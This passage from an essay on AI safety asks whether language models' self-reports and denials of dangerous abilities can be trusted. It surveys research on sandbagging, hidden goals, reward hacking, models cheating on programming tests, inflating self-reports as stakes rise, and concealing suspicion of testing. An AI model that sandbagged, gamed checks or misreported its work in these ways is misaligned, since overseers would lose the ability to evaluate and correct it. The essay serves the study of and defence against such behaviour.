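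An improvement of six points over the next-best tool is modest, and the investigator was still wrong in about four out of ten cases despite having ten guesses. But the adapter gave a correct description at least occasionally for 50 of the 56 models, which is impressive because they were trained not to disclose this information. An investigator can use such a description as a lead and then check whether the model behaves that way, so that the conclusion rests on the model's behaviour rather than its self-report.

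Shenoy and colleagues also tried an adapter on Cedar and Oak, the two sandbagging models from the auditing game. Some kind of sandbagging was reported in 33.0% of the adapter's responses for these two models, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that had other faults. The adapter did not identify either model's specific behavior, such as Oak's underperformance on hacking challenges. The comparison also left out the game's benign models, including Baobab and Yew, which had misled the human testers. The adapter might have raised false alarms about them too.

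The adapters were better at revealing individual behaviours than the reason behind them. One test model had learned dozens of habits that exploited flaws in the system used to score its answers. The adapter revealed 16 of 52 habits, while the model on its own reported two. But the adapter never stated that the model was trying to get high scores.

An adapter has another limitation when the question is about dangerous abilities. It learns by comparing copies of a model that differ in what fine-tuning added, but a model usually acquires its knowledge of virology much earlier, along with everything else. In a test of two behaviours, the adapter described them in 8% and 10% of responses when they were already present in the model used to train it, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added them afterwards. The lower figures are still better than the 0% without an adapter, but the gap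 suggests that the method works best on recent changes.

### Right for the wrong reason

A language model's report can match its internal state even when the state plays no part in producing the report. Researchers call this fault causal bypass. The two match because both are related to something else, such as the text the model has just read. A fuel gauge would have the same fault if it estimated the remaining fuel from the distance driven since the last fill-up. It would be accurate on most days, but its reading wouldn't change if somebody siphoned off half the fuel.

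Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested for this with internal signals that they could measure exactly. In their main experiments, they trained small models to report, for example, how active a particular neuron was when the model read a particular word. They then checked the reports both when the model ran normally on new text and when they replaced the neuron's activity with a different value.

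After ordinary fine-tuning, models reported the neuron's activity well on normal text but often failed when the researchers changed its value. Their reports matched the new value no better than guesses when the signal was in a later layer, unless it came from the end of the text. The models had apparently learned to predict the neuron's activity from other clues, so testing them only on normal text would have made them look introspective.

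The remedy was to also change the values during training and reward the model for reporting the new value. Because the model could no longer infer the answer from the text, it had to read the signal itself. This greatly improved its reports of altered values and also improved its reports on unfamiliar kinds of ordinary text, such as Bengali. But the skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

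A model's denial that it has an ability can have the same fault. If a model reports its predecessors' limits as its own, it will be right as long as it has the same limits. Comparing its denials with its test scores would not reveal the fault, so a developer would have to change the ability and see whether the denial changed too.

In tests by Gu and colleagues, the unlearning method RMU suppressed a model's knowledge of hazardous biology but barely changed the model's self-reports about that knowledge.

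### Checking the grounds without reading the report

Changing an ability is slow and may be impractical in a very large model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) proposes a different test. It compares the parts of a model that produce a behaviour with the parts that produce the model's description of that behaviour. If the description is grounded, these parts should overlap.

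Researchers trained a model to make choices for invented characters, each with hidden preferences. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and only a little about its price. The training data contained choices but no descriptions of the preferences. The researchers then asked the model how much weight Samsa gave to each feature and compared its answer with the choices it had made for him.

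The model's choices became accurate before its descriptions of them did. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the preferences they were meant to follow (1 would be a perfect match), but the preferences it described had a correlation of only 0.25 with its actual choices. By 3,000 steps, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to describe its preferences. A model can therefore perform a task well but describe its own behaviour poorly, and more training on the task may improve its descriptions.

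In one model family, only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of this improvement. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with descriptions that tended to contradict their choices.

The researchers built 32 pairs of models that made equally good choices, but only one model in each pair described its preferences accurately. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to the choices and to the descriptions, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The method does not require anyone to understand what the model wrote.

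This is promising because a false report would not pass the test more easily than a true one. But the researchers built every accurate model on the 3,000-step version and every inaccurate model on the 1,000-step version, so the measure may partly reflect other differences between those two starting points. The measure also compared group averages, while a developer needs to judge a single model. Unlike a preference about washing machines, which shows up in every choice, a hidden ability may not show up in any ordinary behaviour, which would leave nothing to compare the model's denial with.

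Geiping instead trains models to report internal facts that are unlike anything in their training data. In one task, a mixture-of-experts model had to identify which of its expert networks a particular layer had ranked highest for a given word. One of the models has 256 experts in each layer, so a guess would almost always be wrong, and the visible text doesn't contain the answer. The models learned to give such reports without losing any general ability.

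Geiping argues that this kind of training should always use the model's current states. Training changes a model, so an answer recorded earlier may no longer be true of it, and the model can then reproduce that answer only by guessing from the text. Similarly, if a developer used test results from a previous version to train a model to describe its abilities, the model would learn to describe the previous version's abilities instead of its own.

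### Reading a model's state from outside

Developers can also try to read a model's internal state without asking the model for a report. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description contains more information about the activations.

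When Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. A developer looking for sandbagging would want to know about such cases.

A language model writes the description, and the training rewards reconstruction rather than truth, so the description is still not a direct view of the model's thoughts. The two models could in principle settle on wording that carries the right information but misleads a human reader. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, which makes this less worrying but doesn't guarantee that any particular description is correct.

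Another way to read activations is to identify the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for doing this. In their preliminary work, it recovered the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

Demand is growing for tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain models completely to more immediate safety work. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The company already uses these tools for some of its monitoring, but the team does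 not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Even a perfect reading of a model's activations would only reveal what the model was representing at that moment. The right tool might catch a model thinking about how to hide its knowledge of virology while it answers a question, but if the question is about cookery, the activations may contain no trace of what the model could do in a laboratory. Testers would still need to give it tasks that make it use the ability.

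### What would support a claim about ability

The experiments with injected concepts, neurons and preferences all depend on researchers being able to change a fact inside a model. In a comparable experiment on abilities, researchers would take many copies of one model, teach half of them a harmless skill, such as programming in an invented language, and give the other half similar training on something else. Then they would ask every copy whether it could program in that language. If the skilled copies denied it as often as the others, a denial would not be evidence that a copy lacked the skill.

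A difference between the two groups would not be enough, because practice in a skill also exposes a model to text about it, and the model might claim the skill because the subject is familiar. To check for this, the researchers could give some copies plenty of text about the language but no practice in writing it. They could also train another model on the same examples and ask it to predict which copies had the skill, as Binder and colleagues did with behaviour. If the other model's predictions were as accurate as the copies' own statements, those statements would add no information.

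The number of copies limits what such an experiment can establish. If 30 skilled copies all admitted to the skill, the true rate of false denials could still be about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 copies. They would also have to differ in more than random details to count as separate evidence.

The results would also have to hold for abilities that played no part in the training. Tang and colleagues taught a model to report on particular neurons, but the skill did not carry over to other neurons. If self-reports of ability are similar, a model that learned to report accurately on its programming and Finnish might be no better at reporting on its knowledge of virology. Developers can't solve this problem by teaching dangerous skills to hundreds of models.

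Researchers could get closer to testing what models say about dangerous abilities by using harmless skills that resemble dangerous ones in the respects that matter. Some copies of a model could learn to deny knowing the invented language when asked, as models may have learned to deny knowing about weapons. Others could have a goal that admitting the skill would harm. The skill should take many steps to use, because models have so far reported best on a single word or a simple choice. A method that still distinguished skilled copies from unskilled ones under those conditions would be the first good evidence that a model's denial of a dangerous ability could depend on whether it has that ability.

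## What distrust costs, and when a self-report could justify less of it

A developer that ignores a model's denials still has to test the model, restrict it or run it under heavy safeguards. Each of these imposes a burden, and the developer bears only part of it.

### Who pays

Testing takes the time of skilled staff. In the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran, the blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models and still accused two harmless ones. A large company can spare this much time for its main models, but a university group often can't. If only expensive tests count as evidence, most of the evidence will come from the companies that sell the models.

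A false alarm about a harmless model first hurts its developer, through a delayed release or an investigation that finds nothing. It then hurts the model's users. When a developer removes a model's biology knowledge or blocks its biology answers because it can't rule out a danger, a student or a small clinic loses useful help without having any say in the decision.

When testers ignore a model's true admissions about its abilities, the public bears the risk. Suppose a model scores poorly on a virology test, then tells the tester that it would do much better with photographs of the cell cultures. Under a strict rule the tester ignores this, and people may discover the ability only after somebody has misused it. Checking the remark might take an afternoon, so this is the easiest harm of distrust to avoid.

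Over time, ignoring self-reports also hurts everyone who has to judge later models. If no decision depends on self-reports, developers gain little by making them accurate, so the reports stay poor and there is still good reason to ignore them. A developer can avoid this with little effort by recording what each model says about its abilities before the tests and comparing it with the results, while still making its decisions without the reports.

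### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one attempt to make self-reports more accurate. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession, on request, after answering. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. Another model scored the confession for honesty alone, and this score had no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated could therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn a second one by admitting it.

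In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure counts cases in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. The share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in one in ten.

One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

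Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessing honestly is the better strategy because it is easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking has the higher expected reward. When the model then has to confess, it could try to fool the judge again, with the same 50% chance, but pointing to the fake has a higher expected reward because the judge can easily verify it.

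This argument is weaker for misbehaviour that is hard to notice and hard to explain. If a judge would spot subtle sandbagging one time in 200, but would misunderstand an honest account of it one time in ten, the model would get more reward for staying silent than for confessing. Barak and colleagues found that, after confession training, the model's confessions appeared to get worse on one test of sandbagging, although they improved on most other tests. In most of the failures they read, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below a score that would prevent its deployment. A tester could still use the admission, because it shows that the score is too low.

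Much simpler training can have a similar effect. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal to keep confidential, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when these cost far more. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted to having a secret goal, and it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. The ordinary model never admitted to one. AI monitors caught almost none of the secret goals, so a developer who ignored the confessions would have missed nearly all of them. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* describes a related method of training agents to call a reporting tool whenever they behave deceptively.

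Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, questioned a "student" trained to imitate a suspect model instead of the suspect model itself. They took 14 models that had hidden faults and had been trained not to admit them, then trained a fresh student on each one's replies to ordinary chat requests. Under three prompts, the original models admitted their faults about 4%, 7% and 22% of the time, while the students reached 16%, 40% and 65% at their best points in training. The students apparently picked up the faults more readily than the habit of hiding them.

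They also made a student from a model with no hidden fault, to measure how often it would confess falsely. Under the prompt that pressed hardest for an answer, it admitted to 12 of the 14 faults at most 1.5% of the time, but to the other two 16.5% of the time. An admission is therefore much better evidence of some faults than of others.

All of these confessions concern something a model had done, read in its instructions or learned as a habit. A model that has never tried to grow a virus may have no similar knowledge of whether it could. OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from confusion, for example when the model had not noticed its mistake. Confusion is much more likely when the question is about an ability the model has never tried to use. Questioning a student could also mislead, because a weaker student might truthfully deny an ability that the original model has.

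### Paying for disclosure

A developer could also give a model a reason to reveal what it can do. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying models with hidden goals to reveal those goals and to stop undermining tests of their abilities. The payment would be a donation to a foundation that acts for the model. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the model had kept its side of the deal.

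Such a model would have good reason to doubt the offer, since developers routinely put models in fictional situations to see what they do. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) suggests that a company reserve a pair of tags and promise, with narrow exceptions, not to deceive the model in any statement inside them. The company would filter the tags out of users' messages, train its models to recognise the tags, and publish regular reports on whether it had kept its promise.

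There is little evidence yet that payment works. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, who gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do. In some versions they also offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, but the money had no more effect than the chance to take its objection to Fish. The forum user Xodarap offered ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, cash for reporting that they were misaligned. Each model declined in all five runs and described itself as aligned. Both an aligned model and a scheming model that didn't believe the offer would respond this way.

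*Making deals with AIs* suggests that such payments could reduce sandbagging, among other benefits. If a model trusted the offer, its denials would be more informative, by the same logic as the car sellers' certificates. If any model with a skill would take the reward for demonstrating it, a model that declined would probably lack the skill. But the model would have to value the reward more than whatever it gained by hiding the skill, including freedom from the restrictions that would follow if it revealed the skill.

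Transformer points out that paying for evidence of past scheming could encourage a model to scheme and keep evidence of it. Paying for abilities is safer in this respect because the developer can withhold payment until the model has performed the task, so a model without the skill can't get paid by claiming to have it.

### When to skip a test

Suppose that a test costs C and would certainly reveal a capability if the model had it. Let H be the harm of missing the capability and p the probability that it is present. Skipping the test is worthwhile only if

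p × H < C, or equivalently p < C/H

If the test costs $100,000 and missing the capability would do $5 million of harm, the test is worth running when the probability that the model has the capability is above 2%. A self-report is useful only if at least one possible answer would move the developer's estimate across that threshold and so change the decision about testing.

Shenoy and colleagues built an introspection adapter whose answers claimed sandbagging 33.0% of the time for sandbagging models and 15.8% of the time for the others. Suppose those rates held for a single answer from any model, and a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is hiding a dangerous skill by sandbagging.

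A claim of sandbagging has a likelihood ratio of 33.0/15.8, or 2.09, and raises the estimate to about 9.9%. An answer with no such claim has a ratio of 67.0/84.2, or 0.80, and lowers it to about 4.0%. The table shows what the developer should do at four levels of harm.

| Harm of missing the skill, in multiples of the test's cost | Threshold | No report | Sandbagging claimed (9.9%) | Not claimed (4.0%) |
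|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | Skip | Skip | Skip |
| 15 | 6.7% | Skip | Test | Skip |
| 22 | 4.5% | Test | Test | Skip |
| 50 | 2.0% | Test | Test | Test |

The model's self-report changes the decision only in the two middle rows, and it doesn't save much there. When the harm is 22 times the cost of a test, a developer who tests only after a claim of sandbagging runs the test about 17% of the time and misses the skill in 3.35% of cases. Testing and the expected harm from those misses together come to about 90% of the cost of always testing. The saving is greatest, at about 16%, when the harm is exactly 20 times the cost of a test.

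In the last row, the developer should run the test regardless of how the adapter answers. Skipping it after a reassuring answer would raise the expected cost from 1 to about 1.84 times the price of a test. The reassuring answer would need a likelihood ratio of about 0.39 or less to bring the estimate down from 5% to 2%.

A more accurate self-report might justify less distrust. Shenoy and colleagues trained another adapter partly on yes-or-no questions, and it was over 90% accurate about whether a model had a particular behaviour. If it were 90% accurate both for models that sandbag and for models that don't, a "no" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.11 and would lower the estimate to about 0.6%. But fine-tuning had recently added the behaviours in that experiment, and adapters describe such behaviours best.

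The rule also depends on whose harm counts. The developer pays for the test, while most of the harm from a missed weapons skill would fall on other people. If the total harm were 50 times the cost of the test, but the developer would suffer only a tenth of the harm, the threshold based on its own interests would be 20% instead of 2%. It would then skip the test even without a report. Regulators and insurers can correct this by making developers liable for more of the harm or by requiring the test.

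### Ten answers from one model

A developer might try to get below 0.39 by asking repeatedly. If ten answers were independent and none claimed sandbagging, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 0.10, and the estimate would fall from 5% to 0.5%. Five such answers would be enough to justify canceling the test.

Answers from the same model aren't independent, though. Suppose 33% of sandbagging models and 15.8% of other models always claim to be sandbagging, and the rest never do. These figures match the adapter's averages, but each model's later answers only repeat its first. Ten reassuring answers would then have the same likelihood ratio as one, 0.80, and leave the estimate at 4.0%. Real models probably fall somewhere between full independence and pure repetition, and we can't tell where from the averages alone.

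Models can repeat their mistakes when asked the same question again. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and generated three more answers to each. All three matched the original answer on four of the nine questions one model first got wrong, and on two of the other model's eight. The confidence each model stated with its first answer also predicted correctness better than agreement between answers did.

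Varying the question avoids some of this repetition, but the answer can then depend on the wording. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, 4% to 9% of the ratings crossed a cut-off of 80%. A developer who wanted a reassuring answer could therefore try several wordings and keep the best result. Choosing the questions in advance and reporting every answer would prevent this.

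The adapter's rates also come from only two sandbagging models. With thousands of answers, we could measure how those two behave precisely and learn little about a third. If a third model produced claims of sandbagging only 10% of the time, the average for sandbagging models would drop from 33% to about 25%. A reassuring answer would then lower the 5% estimate only to 4.5%.

The two models are also very alike, because the same red team made both from one original model. The adapter's descriptions of them tended to resemble those in its training, such as a claim that the model would answer questions about current events wrongly unless the prompt included a password. Shenoy and colleagues counted any claim of this general kind, and warn that the adapter may have been responding to an incidental feature the models shared with its training examples. Its rates also depended on its training. In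 one comparison, an adapter described other models' harmful behaviour 40.5% of the time, but only 25.6% of the time when harmless models were added to the training.

### Conditions for relaxing distrust

Before skipping a test because a model denies having an ability, a developer would need to know how often models that have the ability falsely deny it. The developer can measure this only on models whose abilities it already knows, such as password-locked models. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm the ability could cause. The table assumes that the developer initially puts the chance that the model has the ability at 5%, and that models without the ability deny it 90% of the time. The last column gives the number of capable models the developer would have to test, with every one admitting the ability, to show with 95% confidence that false denials are rare enough.

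| Harm, in multiples of the test's cost | Threshold | Highest acceptable rate of false denials | Capable models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 35% | 7 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 8.6% | 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 174 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.17% | about 1,750 |

Researchers could easily build seven suitable models, and building 34 would be feasible, but few groups could build 1,750 that differed enough to count as separate evidence. This kind of validation is therefore practical for moderate harms but not for catastrophic ones.

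Self-reports that are accurate for models whose abilities are known could still come from an outdated assumption or a lucky guess. A model's denial of an ability should therefore also be grounded, meaning that it changes when the developer adds or removes the ability. Some self-reports clearly fail this test, such as those that barely changed when the unlearning method RMU suppressed a model's knowledge of biology.

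Reports should also stay the same when the consequences for the model change. *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* describes an experiment in which models could inflate reports of their own performance to influence a decision about their budget. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 did this more often as the sum at stake rose, and more often to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A model avoiding restrictions would understate its performance rather than exaggerate it, but a developer can't rely on a report that changes with the stakes in either direction.

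In a fair test of stability, the model has to believe the stakes are real, but models often suspect that a prompt describing them is part of a test. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) address this by fine-tuning models on invented documents that support the claim in the prompt. In one scenario, a sales assistant was instructed to hide its real goal and told that nobody was monitoring it. It withheld damaging information from a customer 11% of the time before the fine-tuning and 90% afterwards. In a test of sandbagging, teaching models that high scores would be penalized raised the share of questions on which they underperformed from 43% to 96%.

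Developers could use the same method on self-reports by teaching one copy of a model that admitting a skill leads to restrictions, and another copy that admitting it has no consequences. If only the first copy denied the skill, its denials would not be evidence that it lacked the skill. Matching answers would be less conclusive, because the fine-tuning might not have convinced the model. Haroen and colleagues accept this limit in their own work. They also had to build or prompt their deceptive models because none of the 13 ordinary models they first tried reliably hid its behaviour from overseers, which is mildly reassuring about how common such deception is.

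Training should not push a model towards a particular answer about its abilities. OpenAI's confessions nearly meet this condition, because an admission can't reduce the reward for the main answer. But this separation can fail by accident, as it did at Google when a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Later honesty training may not repair the damage. Prasanna and colleagues also tried their method on models whose makers had trained them not to confess, using a different technique. These models admitted their faults at most 1% of the time, and their students improved much less than the others. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the earlier training had damaged the models' knowledge of their faults as well as their willingness to admit them.

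Researchers should also validate the reports in a situation similar to the one where the developer will use them. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found that a model's behavior can differ widely between two situations that look similar. They first asked models whether they would take improper shortcuts in work dilemmas. They then gave models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass every test. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas, but it cheated on 86% of the programming tasks. Two Claude models never cheated.

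In their reasoning, GPT-5.6 and the two other models that cheated recognised the contradiction between the written specification and the tests in 95% of cases, but they clearly disclosed it in only 27%. Part of the problem was ambiguity about which instruction mattered more. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, no model cheated in 280 attempts. The study is about conduct, not ability, but it is a good reason not to assume that what models report in conversation will hold for long, independent work. A developer would need to validate a model's denials of ability in the same kind of work, with questions in the same form.

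A self-report that meets all of these conditions for today's model may not meet them for the next one. Continued random checks would help a developer notice. Suppose a developer skips 200 tests a year, covering different skills and model versions, because its models deny having the skills, and 4% of those denials are false. If it runs 20 of the tests anyway, chosen at random, it has about a 56% chance of finding at least one false denial. With 60 tests, the chance is about 91%. The checks have to use strong elicitation, in case the model is also sandbagging.

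### Partial uses

A developer could take a middle course between believing every self-report and ignoring them all by acting on a model's admissions of ability but not its denials. A report could then add a test or a safeguard but never remove one. A model trying to hide a skill would gain no more by denying it than by staying silent, and the developer would hear about the photographs of cell cultures.

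The rule deliberately overestimates danger. At the adapter's rates, 17% of answers would raise the estimate from 5% to 9.9%, and the other 83% would leave it unchanged. The average estimate would be about 5.8%, although only 5% of models have the skill. This is a minor drawback when the skill is dangerous. The rule also adds nothing if the developer would run the test anyway, as it should when the harm is 50 times the cost of the test. It is most useful for risks that are too unlikely to justify a test on their own, as in the row where the harm is 15 times the cost.

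False admissions could still waste time. If models learned that claiming a skill attracted attention, or confessed whenever testers pressed them to, testers could spend weeks looking for skills the models didn't have. Limiting the time spent on each admission would help.

A developer could also run every test but use the reports to set the order. Suppose the developer has 30 possible dangerous skills to check and puts the chance of each at 5%. If the tests were run in random order, a hidden skill would turn up on average between the 15th and 16th tests. If the developer started with the skills on which the adapter reports sandbagging, the average would fall to about the 13th test. The gain is modest, but a wrong report would only delay a discovery, since every test is still run.

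The order of the tests matters more when there is a deadline. If a developer has time for only ten of the 30 tests, it would find 0.5 hidden skills on average by choosing them at random, and about 0.7 by using the model's reports. However, it would never run the other 20 tests, so a false denial could again keep a skill hidden. The developer could reserve a few of the ten tests for skills chosen at random, or postpone the release.

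When a model's self-reports are detailed, using them to decide the order of tests also works better than heeding its admissions. If a model says it struggles with protein chemistry but could probably plan a laboratory's purchases, testers can start with purchase planning, even if they don't believe it struggles with the chemistry.

### The case for never relaxing

Even if researchers met every condition, a sceptic could argue that their evidence would no longer hold once a developer acted on it. A model would have gained nothing by denying an ability during the research, but once denials led to lighter scrutiny, a model that was hiding an ability would have a reason to deny it. The developer would have a reason to want denials too, because a convincing one would make the model cheaper to release. If the developer repeatedly chose versions that gave reassuring answers, it could end up with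 a model that denied everything, without planning to.

The sceptic could add that a model's denials of an ability are least useful where developers most want them. Researchers can check a denial only by measuring the ability, which makes the denial unnecessary, and without a check they have no grounds for believing it. A developer that trusts a denial and skips a test saves at most the cost of the test, while a mistake about a model's ability to help build a weapon could lead to thousands of deaths.

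The argument about incentives also applies to tests. A low score leads to lighter scrutiny, so a model has a reason to sandbag and a developer has a reason to use weak elicitation. Developers respond by testing harder and letting outsiders check their work, and random checks could serve the same purpose for self-reports. Tests do have one advantage, because elicitation can raise a score that a model was holding down, whereas pressing a model about its abilities may just produce the same denial.

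The dilemma about checking is less serious than it looks. Doctors can compare a questionnaire with biopsies in some patients and then use it for others without doing a biopsy on each one. This works if the new patients resemble the earlier ones and doctors still do some biopsies. It is harder to do with AI models because each new model may differ from its predecessors in the ability that matters.

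Never relying on denials also takes time that researchers could spend reducing other risks. A team that spends a month confirming that a small translation model can't design a virus loses a month it could have spent on a model that might be able to. For a skill whose misuse would cost 50 times as much as a test, seven well-chosen models could be enough to measure how accurate denials are, and occasional random checks could catch later changes. For a skill that could kill thousands of people, the threshold would be so low that no feasible number of model organisms could justify skipping the test. The sceptic is right about those skills, at least until researchers can determine what a denial is based on by examining a model's internals instead of counting its correct answers.
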